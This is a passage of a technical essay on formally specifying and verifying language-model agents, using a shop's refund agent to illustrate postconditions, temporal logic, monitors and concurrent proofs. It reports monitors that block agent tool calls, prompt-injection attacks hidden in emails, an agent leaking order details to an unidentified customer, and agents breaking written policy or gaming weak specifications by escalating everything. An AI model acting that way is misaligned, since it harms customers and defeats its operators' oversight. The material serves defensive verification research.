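For example, let x ↦ 3 mean that the memory cell at address x contains 3, and let [x] := 2 store 2 in that cell. The frame rule extends a triple about one cell to a triple about two:

    {x ↦ 3} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2}
    {x ↦ 3 * y ↦ 3} [x] := 2 {x ↦ 2 * y ↦ 3}

If x and y were the same address, the second precondition would be false, because a single cell cannot be in both parts. Similarly, if the balance is stored outside the list, a proof that describes only the list is enough to show that the sorting routine does not change the balance, so the routine's contract does not have to mention it.

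The frame rule depends on a program text that shows which memory the program can reach, and an agent with general tools has no such text. Its developers know that it can send emails, run commands and fill in web forms, but the language model composes the contents at runtime, and the effects depend on the people and systems that receive them. An email to the warehouse might lead an employee to ship a replacement. No description of the agent's own memory covers everything an email can affect, so there is no defined region to keep separate from R.

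Developers can recover part of the frame rule by giving the agent narrower tools. If its database login can write only to the refund table, it cannot change any other table. But this does not limit what an employee might do after reading the refund table.

### Vouchers instead of refunds

Suppose the shop's refund tool makes both of its checks, and the agent also has a tool voucher(v), which adds v to a variable called "vouchers". The shop's only formal requirement is still

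    0 ≤ refunded ≤ price

An agent told to leave customers satisfied could refund the full 300 and then issue vouchers worth another 500 without violating the invariant. The shop's requirements are too weak to rule this out. The model itself is accurate and includes the vouchers, whereas the transfer tool caused trouble by moving money that the model left out.

Adding "vouchers = 0" to the requirement would stop this, but the agent could still offer a year of free delivery. Requiring that nothing changes except "refunded" would be too strict, because the agent has to record its decision and email the customer.

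A better approach is to list what the agent may change, set a limit for each item, and require everything else to stay the same. If the shop later introduces loyalty points, awarding any would break the rule until somebody sets a limit for them. With a list of forbidden changes, the agent could give away points until somebody noticed. Both kinds of list cover only the variables in the model. If the agent promises in an email that the next order will be half price, the database may record only that it sent an email.

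### Translating requests into formal goals

The people who know what an agent should achieve rarely write formal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate their requests into it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls specification the bottleneck for verifying agents. It reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A verifier given the wrong formula may pass an unsafe plan, the survey warns, which gives people false assurance.

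The translations were written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for automated planning. A domain file describes the available actions, with their preconditions and effects, and a problem file gives an initial state and a goal. A planner looks for a sequence of actions C that makes the triple {initial state} C {goal} true. A language model that writes the problem file therefore writes a precondition and a postcondition.

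One small problem has three blocks, with b1 alone on the table and b2 on top of b3. The request is to turn each tower upside down, so b3 should end up on b2, with b1 and b2 on the table. Suppose the translation gives only "b3 is on b2" as the goal. The planner can put b2 on the table and then b3 on top of it, which is correct. It can also put b2 on b1 and then b3 on b2, which makes a single tower of three blocks. Both plans take four steps and satisfy the goal as written, so the planner could return either one.

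Both figures in the survey come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), which used templates to create 145,918 pairs, each with an English description and a correct problem file. The pairs cover three toy domains, in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for instance by asking for all the blocks in one tower.

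Many different files can express the same problem, so Zuo and colleagues could not simply compare the text. Their checker first adds to each goal any facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. It then represents each file as a graph of objects and facts, and tests whether renaming the objects can make the two graphs match.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Of the files that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any examples, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem with a solution, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The largest Gemma model scored 34.2% after further training for the task, so the survey's range consists of just two scores from 2024. Many of the errors were mundane. The models often assigned types to objects in domains that do not use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

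Newer models do much better. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 60 Planetarium problems each. A file had to pass several checks, including a search for a valid plan and a language model's comparison of the file with the description. If it failed, the model that wrote it could try again up to twice. None of the checks used the correct file, so the researchers could use it afterwards to count the wrong files that had passed. The table gives the results for prompts without examples.

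| Model | Right meaning at first attempt | Passed every check in the end | Right meaning in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.3% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |

These problems were probably easier than the original ones. Together with similar problems from another benchmark, they averaged about 18 facts, whereas about four-fifths of Planetarium's problems have more than 40. But GPT-4.1 mini still did badly, so easier problems cannot be the whole explanation. The survey's range no longer reflects how well language models can do this task.

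The risk of false assurance is smaller than it was, but it remains. GPT-5.5 finished 59 of its problems, and all 59 files passed every check, but four described the wrong problem. The language-model check was weak in the main experiments, which used GPT-4.1 mini. Its verdicts agreed with the researchers' on only 13 of the 24 files they judged by hand. It accepted three files that did not match their descriptions and rejected eight that did.

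Problems that involve time and quantities are harder to assess. Of GPT-5.5's files, 98.3% passed every check, but only 6.7% matched the reference file. The true error rate is unknown because a file can differ from the reference and still be correct, and Rosa and colleagues had no test of meaning for these problems.

Planetarium also makes translation easier than it would be for most agents. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that the benchmark supplies a fixed domain for every problem and has only three domains. Rosa and colleagues add that the descriptions are much closer to formal notation than ordinary speech is. But in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models informal goals written by video-game testers, and every model translated more than 92% of them correctly. The remaining failures came from ambiguous wording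 and limitations of the domain description.

Better translation does not help with either of those causes. If the shop asks its agent to settle complaints fairly, and the formal language contains only the variables "refunded", "price" and "vouchers", a model has to turn "fairly" into a formula about those three. It might choose refunded = price, which is easy to check but would be unfair to the shop if the customer had broken the item.

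### Accepting a class of outcomes

One response is to write a postcondition that many different outcomes can satisfy. Postconditions have always allowed this, since infinitely many values satisfy x > 1. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, applies the idea to business agents by including outcomes in which the agent does not finish the job itself. The agent may abstain from a conclusion when the evidence is inadequate, escalate the case to a person accountable for the decision, or ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request.

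Song also wants contracts to separate missing evidence from evidence that something did not happen. Suppose a customer claims that a parcel never arrived, and the agent looks up the delivery record:

| Result of the lookup | Example | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | The record shows a delivery on 3 May | Decide the case |
| Empty match | The search worked but found no record | Abstain or escalate, unless the contract accepts a missing record as proof of non-delivery |
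| Lookup error | The courier's database did not respond | Abstain or escalate |
| Stale | The record is older than the contract permits | Abstain or escalate |

Without this distinction, an agent might treat a database failure as proof that the parcel never arrived, and pay the refund.

A wider class of outcomes is easier to satisfy, including in ways that nobody wants. If the postcondition is "the customer has received the refund or an employee has the case", an agent can satisfy it by escalating every complaint. The shop can prevent this by attaching a condition to each outcome:

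    evidence complete ∧ entitled → refunded = price
    evidence complete ∧ ¬entitled → refunded = 0
    evidence incomplete → refunded = 0 ∧ escalated

Song's contracts similarly state when the agent must abstain or escalate, and a separate measure tracks how often it abstains unnecessarily.

Some requirements still have no formula. Song uses ordinary code to check things like permissions and whether a cited document exists, and a language model with a scoring guide to judge the rest. If the model cannot reach a verdict, the run counts as a failure under a safety rule but is left out of the score under a quality rule. The agent also has to succeed repeatedly. One measure, pass^k, counts a scenario as passed only if the agent succeeds in all k trials. An agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each trial would pass eight in a row only about 66% of the time.

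Song presents a method for writing and testing requirements and illustrates it with two examples, one of them an invented approval process for product reviews, but offers no proofs or controlled experiments. The method's main advantage over a simple ceiling is that it can require the agent to do something useful. However, it relies on another language model for part of the judgement, and that model can be wrong.

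### Listing only what must never happen

The shop can also leave "fairly" undefined and specify only what the agent must never do. The refund ceiling is a partial specification of this kind. A proof of it can treat the agent's behaviour as an arbitrary choice, and the shop need not decide what a good settlement looks like. Some prohibitions, such as never opening an order before checking the customer's identity, concern the sequence of actions and need a logic that describes whole traces.

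An agent can satisfy every prohibition by doing nothing, so prohibitions work best alongside a class of acceptable outcomes. Song combines the two by enforcing prohibitions outside the model and separately testing the quality of the agent's decisions. The shop could then prove that the ceiling holds and test for fairness, without claiming equal confidence in both.

Whether a partial specification is safe depends on what the agent can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that whether an omission is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. For example, the sorting routine's incomplete postcondition, "the output is in order", is harmless if the routine can change the list only by swapping two entries. Swaps never add or remove a number, so the output must be a rearrangement of the input even though the postcondition does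 not require it. Likewise, the shop needs no rule about vouchers if the agent cannot issue or promise them.

### Is every specification of harm incomplete?

A more general rule such as "never cause harm" would cover vouchers, misleading emails and much else. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the claim that nobody can specify harm completely. The claim applies to any system for which something outside the specification determines what counts as harm.

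The argument uses two quantities from information theory. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and let I be the specification's verdict. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about O before we know the verdict. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the verdict removes. Young's theorem is that the verdict never removes all of it:

    I(O; I) < H(O)

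By definition, I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I), where H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the verdict. The theorem therefore amounts to the claim that some uncertainty always remains. Young only sketches a proof, and the sketch comes close to assuming the conclusion because it derives the remaining uncertainty from the assumption that harm is external to the specification.

A postcondition can sometimes be written exactly even when someone outside the system defines the outcome. A bank decides what counts as an overdraft, for example, but a shop can copy the bank's rule exactly, which leaves no uncertainty. Harm is harder to define because people disagree about it and keep meeting cases that no existing rule anticipated. These observations about people and the world are good reasons to expect any definition of harm to be incomplete, but they don't follow from information theory.

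Even if the theorem is true, it does not show that partial specifications are unsafe. Suppose an agent can make eight equally likely requests, four of which are harmful, so H(O) is 1 bit. The table compares three rules for blocking requests.

| The rule blocks | Harmful requests that get through | I(O; I) |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the harmful requests | 1 | 0.55 bits |
| All four harmful requests and one harmless one | 0 | 0.55 bits |
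| All eight requests | 0 | 0 bits |

If the rule blocks three of the four harmful requests, five requests get through, and one of those is harmful. The uncertainty about a request in that group is 0.72 bits, and the group contains 5/8 of all requests, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.45 bits and the rule has removed 0.55. If the rule instead blocks all four harmful requests and one harmless one, the uncertain group is the five blocked requests. This rule also removes 0.55 bits, but it lets no harmful requests through. Blocking every request removes no uncertainty but prevents every harm, though it also makes the agent useless.

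A rule that loses information may therefore allow too much or block too much. A shop that wants safety can choose rules that err towards blocking, if it knows enough to tell which requests might be harmful. Young accepts that systems can operate safely with incomplete specifications.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful about defining harm formally. Their starting point is that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose a customer is entitled to 300 and the agent pays 120 when it could have paid everything. If the default is full payment, the agent has harmed the customer. If the default is what the customer would have had without the agent, which is nothing, the agent has not harmed the customer. The formula is precise, but someone still has to choose the default, and most disagreement about harm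 will probably be about that choice.

People may also want to change the default after seeing how it works in practice. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that the weakness lies in closed specifications, which nobody can revise, rather than in specification itself. The shop could revise its specification to add a clause about vouchers once it discovered the problem. It would then need a new proof, because the old one establishes only the old requirement. Vouchers the agent had already issued would still be valid.

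## Behaviour that has no end point

Even a perfect postcondition guarantees nothing about a program that never ends. Suppose the shop runs its agent as a standing service, which handles a complaint and then waits for another:

    while true do handle the next complaint

If a program C never finishes, {P} C {false} is true for every precondition P. Since "false" implies everything, the consequence rule gives {P} C {Q} for every Q. For example, "every customer has received a refund" and "no customer has received a refund" are both valid postconditions of C.

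The shop could treat each complaint as a separate run with its own end, but many of its rules govern the steps an agent takes, not the final state. An agent that cancels an order before checking whether it is eligible can end in the same state as one that checks first.

Amir Pnueli (1977) raised the problem for operating systems, which are not supposed to halt. He proposed specifications that describe a whole run, such as "whenever a request arrives, the system later grants it".

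### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states or actions in one run. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes every trace infinite by repeating the last state of any run that ends. A property is a set of these traces, and a program has the property if all its traces are in the set.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Formally, every trace that violates it has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. "The agent never refunds more than the price" is a safety property, because once the agent has refunded 400 on an order that cost 300, nothing it does later makes the trace acceptable.

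A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Any finite beginning of an execution can be continued in a way that satisfies the property. "The customer eventually receives the refund" is a liveness property, because even after ten years without a payment, the money could still arrive. Adding a ten-day deadline makes it a safety property, because a violation is visible once the ten days are over.

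Partial correctness is a safety property, where the bad event is that the program ends in a state that violates the postcondition. Termination is a liveness property. Total correctness requires both. Alpern and Schneider prove that every other trace property is also the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their proof uses topology, but a direct argument also works. For any property P, let S contain every trace whose finite opening parts all have some continuation in P. S is a safety property, and it includes P. Let L contain all the traces in P and all the traces outside S. Then P is exactly the set of traces in both S and L. L is a liveness property because every finite opening part has a continuation in L. If an opening part has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

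The theorem is useful because safety and liveness properties need different proofs. An invariant can establish a safety property, while proving a liveness property usually requires a quantity that cannot decrease forever.

### Two temporal formulas

Pnueli's temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and U means "until". The shop might write:

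    G (0 ≤ refunded ≤ price)
    G (approved → F paid)

The upper formula reads "at every moment, the amount refunded is between zero and the price". It expresses the ceiling from the refund proof as a safety property. The lower formula reads "at every moment, if the shop approves a refund, then it pays at that moment or later". It has the same form as Pnueli's requirement for operating systems.

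The lower formula does not require a separate payment for each refund. If the shop approves three refunds and then makes one payment, that payment satisfies the formula for all three, because it comes after each approval. To require three payments, the shop has to number the refunds and write a formula for each number.

### Recording the past

Ordinary Hoare logic can handle "check eligibility before cancelling" with a history variable, which records what has happened so far. Let "checked" be the set of orders that have passed the check and "cancelled" the set of orders that the agent has cancelled. Both sets start empty, and the agent has two tools:

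    check(n):   if order n is eligible then checked := checked ∪ {n}
    cancel(n):  if n ∈ checked then cancelled := cancelled ∪ {n}

The invariant is cancelled ⊆ checked, which means every cancelled order is also in "checked". It holds at the start because both sets are empty. A check can only enlarge "checked", which preserves the invariant. For a cancellation, the assignment rule requires cancelled ∪ {n} ⊆ checked, which follows from the invariant and the test that n is in "checked". Since cancelling an order doesn't change "checked", the check must have come first. Like the refund proof, this proof holds whatever the agent decides to do.

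A single yes-or-no variable would not be enough, because the agent could check order 17 and then cancel order 18. The set records only that an order was eligible when the agent checked it, so the cancellation tool has to check again if the order might have shipped since then.

The same method works for every safety property. If a history variable stores the whole trace so far, the invariant can be "this trace still has an acceptable continuation". The assertion language must be able to express that condition, which may be complicated.

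*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that keeps such a record for language-model agents. It stores the inputs and outputs of each tool call, along with relevant facts from the tools' databases. One of its rules lets a customer-service agent open an order only after successfully looking up a user by email, and only if that user owns the order. Before each call, an automatic solver checks whether adding the call to the record would break a rule. In one test case without Agent-C, an agent supervised by a second language model disclosed an order's details to a customer it had not identified.

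Kamath and colleagues measured conformance, the share of runs that broke none of the written rules, on retail and airline tasks. Agent-C raised it from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 100% is expected because Agent-C blocks calls that break the rules. Less predictably, the agents also completed slightly more tasks without a violation. GPT-5 rose from 66.1% to 70.6% and Sonnet from 71.8% to 75.2%.

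### Why a refund may never arrive

An invariant alone cannot prove that the shop eventually pays an approved refund, because no finite part of a trace violates this requirement. The proof also needs a quantity that decreases until the payment happens.

A program that never ends can still have a quantity that counts down to zero. Suppose an ordinary program keeps approved refunds in a queue and pays the oldest one on each pass. If six refunds are ahead of a customer's, that number falls by one on each pass until it reaches zero, and the program pays the customer on the next pass. New refunds join the back of the queue, so they never increase the number.

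This argument fails if we model the agent as choosing its actions arbitrarily. Instead of paying, the agent may keep looking up the same order forever, which leaves the queue unchanged.

Another approach is to assume fairness, which rules out traces that ignore an available option forever. Apt and Olderog illustrate it with a program that starts with x = 1 and runs until x is 0. At each step, it can add 1 to x if x is positive, or set x to 0 if x is greater than some fixed number, say 3. Without fairness, it could keep adding 1 forever. Weak fairness requires the program to eventually choose any option that stays available from some moment on. Setting x to 0 stays available once x reaches 4, so the program must end.

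Now suppose the program may set x to 0 only when x is odd. As x increases, this option is available at every other step, so weak fairness does not apply. Strong fairness requires the program to eventually choose any option that keeps becoming available, even if the option is unavailable at some steps in between. Under that assumption, the program ends.

Apt and Olderog also explain how to turn fairness into an ordinary termination proof. Each option gets a counter that starts at an arbitrary whole number and drops by one whenever the option is available but the program chooses another. The program must choose an available option with the lowest counter, so it cannot pass over any of them forever.

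Engineers can justify a fairness assumption for a scheduler that they built to give every process a turn. They have no such justification for a language-model agent. If its choices can be arbitrary, it may never call the refund tool. Even a fairness assumption would not guarantee a refund, because an agent could satisfy it by calling refund(0) repeatedly, which pays nothing.

The shop would do better to give the job to another component, such as a scheduled program that pays any approved refund still outstanding after ten days. The number of days left is then the decreasing quantity, and the shop can prove the program will send the payment if the program keeps running.

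### Requirements on pairs of runs

Some requirements compare different runs, so they are neither safety nor liveness properties, nor a combination of the two. Suppose Ann and Ben each return an order that cost 300, with identical damage, and the shop wants to treat them equally. A trace in which Ann receives 200 does not violate this requirement by itself, and neither does a trace in which Ben receives 100, because the other customer might receive the same amount. But a system that can produce both traces treats Ann and Ben unequally.

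Secrecy has the same form. An agent's replies reveal nothing about a customer's credit score if all runs that differ only in the score produce the same replies.

Relational Hoare logic can state such requirements because its assertions describe two runs at once. In this example, the subscripts 1 and 2 mark the values in each run:

    {price₁ = price₂} refund := price / 2 {refund₁ = refund₂}

Applying the assignment rule to both runs turns the postcondition into price₁/2 = price₂/2, which follows from the precondition. If the program paid the full price to anyone called Ann, the proof would fail, because the precondition does not require the two customers to have the same name.

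When a program makes arbitrary choices, two runs can differ even if no secret affects them. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) covers such programs, and a proof assistant has checked that its rules are sound and complete. The logic can express a weaker form of secrecy, which requires any reply possible with one credit score to be possible with every other.

But treating the agent as an arbitrary choice is unsafe for this requirement. Suppose the secret score and the reply can each be 0 or 1. If the reply is an arbitrary choice, both replies are possible whatever the score, so the requirement holds. A real agent might always reply with the score, which the model permits but which reveals the secret every time. A safety proof carries over to the real agent because it covers every trace the agent could produce, but a proof that some trace is possible does not, because the real agent may never produce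 that trace.

The shop can still prove secrecy if it keeps the credit score out of everything the agent reads. The reply then depends only on the other inputs and any random numbers the language model uses, so two runs with the same values for these give the same reply, whatever the neural network computes. Hiding customers' names helps with equal treatment in the same way, but two people who describe the same damage in different words still give the agent different inputs.

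### Thirty requirements for agents that delegate

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) uses temporal logic to specify systems in which a host agent delegates work. For example, a user might ask for a budget and a $1,000 investment. The host agent would have one agent gather market data, another calculate the risk and a third make the investment.

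Sixteen of the requirements concern the host agent, and another 14 concern the life cycle of a sub-task, which passes through states such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". Many of the formulas use a branching form of temporal logic, in which A means "in every possible future" and E means "in some possible future". The table paraphrases four of them.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
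| AG (request → AF response) | Every request eventually gets a response |
| AG (start(i) → all sub-tasks that i needs are complete) | No sub-task starts too early |
| AG (state = completed → previous state = in progress) | Only a sub-task in progress can become complete |
| EF response | Some possible run leads to a response |

The "previous state" in the third row is a history variable. The last row has no equivalent in Pnueli's logic, which describes one trace at a time. Leslie Lamport's *'Sometime' is Sometimes 'Not Never'* explains the two kinds of logic and argues that Pnueli's is more useful for concurrent systems.

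Allegrini and colleagues explain EF response as requiring that a response is always possible. The formula is weaker, because it is true even if one run leads to a response and another gets stuck forever. Their explanation matches AG EF response, which requires that a response is still possible at every moment of every run.

Some of the requirements also conflict when a sub-task fails permanently. Suppose the agent that gathers market data fails and has no replacement. The risk calculation needs that data, so the host agent is never allowed to start it. Another requirement forbids any response to the user until every sub-task has started, yet the first row of the table requires a response. If the host agent keeps its original plan, it cannot satisfy all three requirements, and even reporting the failure would break one.

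Allegrini and colleagues assume that outside agents and tools always reply eventually, and that the module that vets them works correctly. Engineers can satisfy the first assumption by counting a timeout as a reply. But other requirements are that the host agent eventually works out what the user wants and that its language model then builds a plan. Nobody can prove this if the model's output is treated as an arbitrary choice. Allegrini and colleagues leave checking actual code against the requirements to future work, so their paper provides a list of properties to prove, and the list still needs some corrections.

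### Contracts over a whole session

ContrAgent applies temporal logic to running agents. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each contract as an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent's behaviour. The assumption is like a precondition that covers the whole session, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. The guarantee might be that the agent pays a refund only after a policy check:

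    (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

This reads "either the agent pays no refund until it checks the policy, or it never pays a refund". The second half is needed because "until" requires the check to happen eventually. Without the second half, a session with no check and no refund would violate the contract.

Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and changes state after each action. The automaton for this rule needs only three states: "not checked", "checked" and "violated". Its current state acts as a history variable. A monitor is a program that checks each proposed action against the specification and can block it. If the agent proposes a refund in the "not checked" state, the monitor rejects it and tells the agent to check the policy first.

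ContrAgent also accepts liveness requirements, such as "the agent eventually sends a confirmation after each refund". This requirement remains pending while the session continues. When the session is about to end, ContrAgent prompts the agent to send any missing confirmation, and records a failure if the agent still does not send it.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven domains, with 40 tasks in each. The agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model.

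| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. But the agent completed only 68% of the permitted tasks under ContrAgent, because a monitor cannot make an agent more capable.

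The same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs when Xiao and colleagues applied them to recorded runs from 23 models, and only 55% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the 98% figure is not a general detection rate. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to gaps in what the contracts cover. Two of the three also work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software, so an independent test would be valuable.

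Another test used recorded attacks on 22 models. The attacks hid instructions in emails and other material that the agents read. ContrAgent's checks would have reduced the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. In most of the remaining successful attacks, the agent made no harmful tool call. Some affected only the text of its reply, which these checks did not cover.

Checking only the final state can miss many violations along the way. One customer-service benchmark scores agents only on the final contents of a database, much as a postcondition would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of the tasks, depending on the domain. When Xiao and colleagues also required it to follow the written policy every time, its score fell to zero in all three domains. This was mainly because the agent broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same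 turn in at least 97% of its successful runs. Without that rule, its scores were 59%, 26% and 19%.

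## Several agents acting on shared state

The proof of the refund ceiling covered one agent, whose refund tool finished each request before starting the next. Suppose the shop now runs two agents, A and B, each with its own copy of the tool, and both are handling complaints about the same order. The price is 300 and the customer has already received 100. Each agent decides to refund another 150, and the two copies of the tool happen to take turns like this:

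| Step | Agent | What its tool does | refunded afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Reads refunded = 100 and finds that 100 + 150 ≤ 300 | 100 |
| 2 | B | Reads refunded = 100 and finds that 100 + 150 ≤ 300 | 100 |
| 3 | A | Adds 150 | 250 |
| 4 | B | Adds 150 | 400 |

Each copy of the tool is correct when it runs alone. If A had finished before B started, B's tool would have refused the payment because 250 + 150 is more than 300. The total exceeds the ceiling only because B's check comes between A's check and A's payment.

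A slightly different tool would also hide the error. If each copy calculates the new total from the value it read earlier, both write 250 to the database. That total is within the ceiling, although the customer has received 400.

### Combining separate proofs

Hoare's 1972 rule for parallel programs covers only disjoint processes, meaning that neither changes a variable the other uses. In the rule, S₁ ∥ S₂ means that the two processes run at the same time, with their steps interleaved in any order.

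| If these hold | then this holds |
|---|---|
| {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, and neither process changes a variable in the other's program or assertions | {P₁ ∧ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂} |

Bergstra and Middelburg (2019), in *Using Hoare Logic in a Process Algebra Setting*, give a small example that the rule cannot handle. One process runs i := i + 1 twice, while another runs i := 0 once. If i starts at 0 and each assignment is a single uninterrupted step, there are three possible runs:

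| When i := 0 runs | Values of i | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before both additions | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Between them | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| After both | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0 |

The final value of i is 0, 1 or 2, but the rule cannot prove this because it does not allow both processes to change i. The additions alone take i from 0 to 2, and the other process alone leaves i at 0. If we applied the rule anyway, joining these postconditions would give i = 2 ∧ i = 0, which is impossible, and we would wrongly prove that the program never finishes.

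Susan Owicki solved this problem in her 1975 thesis, and published the method with her supervisor, David Gries. Their method compares the proofs of the processes, including the assertions in the middle. A proof outline is a program with an assertion written before and after each statement. Two outlines are interference-free if no assignment in one can make an assertion in the other false. For every assertion R in one outline, and every assignment x := t in the other with precondition "pre", this triple must be true:

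    {R ∧ pre} x := t {R}

If all these triples are true, the preconditions and postconditions of the two processes can be joined as in Hoare's rule. In Bergstra and Middelburg's example, the obvious outline for the additions fails this test, but a weaker one passes:

| Point in the process that adds | Obvious assertion | Assertion that survives i := 0 |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | i = 0 | i = 0 |
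| After one addition | i = 1 | i is 0 or 1 |
| After both additions | i = 2 | i is 0, 1 or 2 |

Setting i to 0 makes "i = 1" false, but every assertion in the last column allows 0. The outline for the other process can use "true" before i := 0 and "i is 0, 1 or 2" after it. The additions preserve that postcondition because their preconditions limit i to 0 before the first addition and to 0 or 1 before the second. Together, the outlines prove that i ends as 0, 1 or 2.

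The two separate proofs were therefore not enough. Somebody had to weaken the assertions in one process to allow for what the other does. Bergstra and Middelburg left interference freedom out of their logic because proving it is often hard. They recommend calculating the possible runs algebraically in these cases.

### Finding and repairing the refund error

In the refund example, A's outline needs the assertion refunded + 150 ≤ 300, or refunded ≤ 150, between its check and its payment. B's outline has the same assertion before B's payment, so the test is:

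    {refunded ≤ 150} refunded := refunded + 150 {refunded ≤ 150}

This triple is false, since the payment can raise "refunded" from 100 to 250. The test reveals the error without anyone having to think of the order of steps that triggers it.

The usual repair is an atomic section, a piece of program that runs without interruption from other processes. Angle brackets mark it:

    ⟨if refunded + a ≤ price then refunded := refunded + a⟩

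No other agent can now act between the check and the payment. The ceiling is the only remaining assertion that other agents could make false, and every atomic section preserves it.

A tool might make a section atomic by locking the order's record, but locking can cause deadlock. If A locks the order and waits for the customer's account, while B locks the account and waits for the order, neither can continue. Owicki and Gries's outlines can be used to rule this out by listing the situations in which every unfinished process is waiting, and showing that in each one the assertions at those points cannot all be true. For example, if both agents always lock the order first, B cannot hold the account while it waits for the order.

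Some proofs also need variables that the program does not have. Suppose A and B each make one unconditional payment of 100 on a new order, and the shop wants to prove that the total, "refunded", ends at 200. When "refunded" is 100, either agent could have made the payment. The proof can add two history variables, paidA and paidB, which start at 0. Each agent updates its own variable in the same atomic step as its payment, so the invariant is refunded = paidA + paidB. The proof for A shows that paidA ends at 100, the proof for B shows the same for paidB, and neither agent changes the other's variable, so the total is 200. Owicki and Gries allow the added variables to be removed once the proof is complete, because they never affect what the program does.

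Proving that parallel programs end is harder still. Owicki and Gries required that no process increase the quantity used to prove that another process's loop ends. Apt and Olderog report that a 1990 paper found a simple program that runs forever even though this method "proves" that it ends. The method did not check the assertions in the termination argument for interference.

### Rely and guarantee conditions

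Checking interference freedom requires the full proof outline of every agent. If ten agents each have five assertions and two assignments, there are 10 × 9 × 5 × 2 = 900 triples to check, and adding an agent means comparing its outline with all the others.

In 1981 Cliff Jones proposed specifying interference between components in their contracts. A rely condition R limits what other components may do to shared state while a given component runs. A guarantee condition G limits what that component may do to the state. Both conditions relate values before a step to values after it. For example, if refunded′ is the value of refunded after a step, refunded′ ≥ refunded means that the step does not reduce the amount refunded.

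The extended claim ⟨R, G⟩ : {P} S {Q} concerns runs of S that start with P true and in which every step by other components satisfies R. In such a run, every step of S satisfies G, and if S finishes, Q holds. The rule for two processes has four premises:

| Premise | Purpose |
|---|---|
| ⟨R₁, G₁⟩ : {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and ⟨R₂, G₂⟩ : {P₂} S₂ {Q₂} | Each process meets its own contract |
| R ∨ G₁ → R₂ | S₂ can tolerate any step by S₁ or by components outside the pair |
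| R ∨ G₂ → R₁ | S₁ can tolerate any step by S₂ or by components outside the pair |
| G₁ ∨ G₂ → G | Every step by either process satisfies the pair's joint guarantee |

The conclusion is ⟨R, G⟩ : {P₁ ∧ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂}.

With the original refund tools, A needs refunded ≤ 150 to remain true between its check and its payment. It could rely on other agents never increasing the amount (refunded′ ≤ refunded). But B's guarantee has to permit B's own payment of 150, so it does not imply A's rely condition, and the rule does not apply.

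With the atomic tool, every rely and guarantee condition can be the same formula:

    price′ = price ∧ (refunded ≤ price → refunded′ ≤ price)

The formula means that no step changes the price, and that any step that starts within the ceiling ends within it. The atomic section satisfies the formula because it pays only after a successful check. The three implications in the rule are then trivial, and the ceiling holds however the agents take turns. If A pays 150 first, "refunded" becomes 250 and the tool refuses B's request.

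The pair now has a contract of the same form as each agent's, so the shop can apply the rule again to add more agents without looking at the earlier agents' code. But A cannot prove that its refund of 150 will go through, because its rely condition allows B to use up the money first. A stricter rely condition would let A prove more, but fewer agents would satisfy it. Apt and Olderog warn that finding suitable conditions may be as difficult as proving interference freedom.

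### Agents from other organisations

To use the rule, the shop must know which agents can act, what state they share and what each may do to it. How much of this the shop can know depends partly on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, distinguishes three tiers by the minimum governance that the interacting agents have in common. The table applies these tiers to the shop.

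| Tier | Example | Status of a rely condition |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | The shop's two refund agents | The shop can impose it on both |
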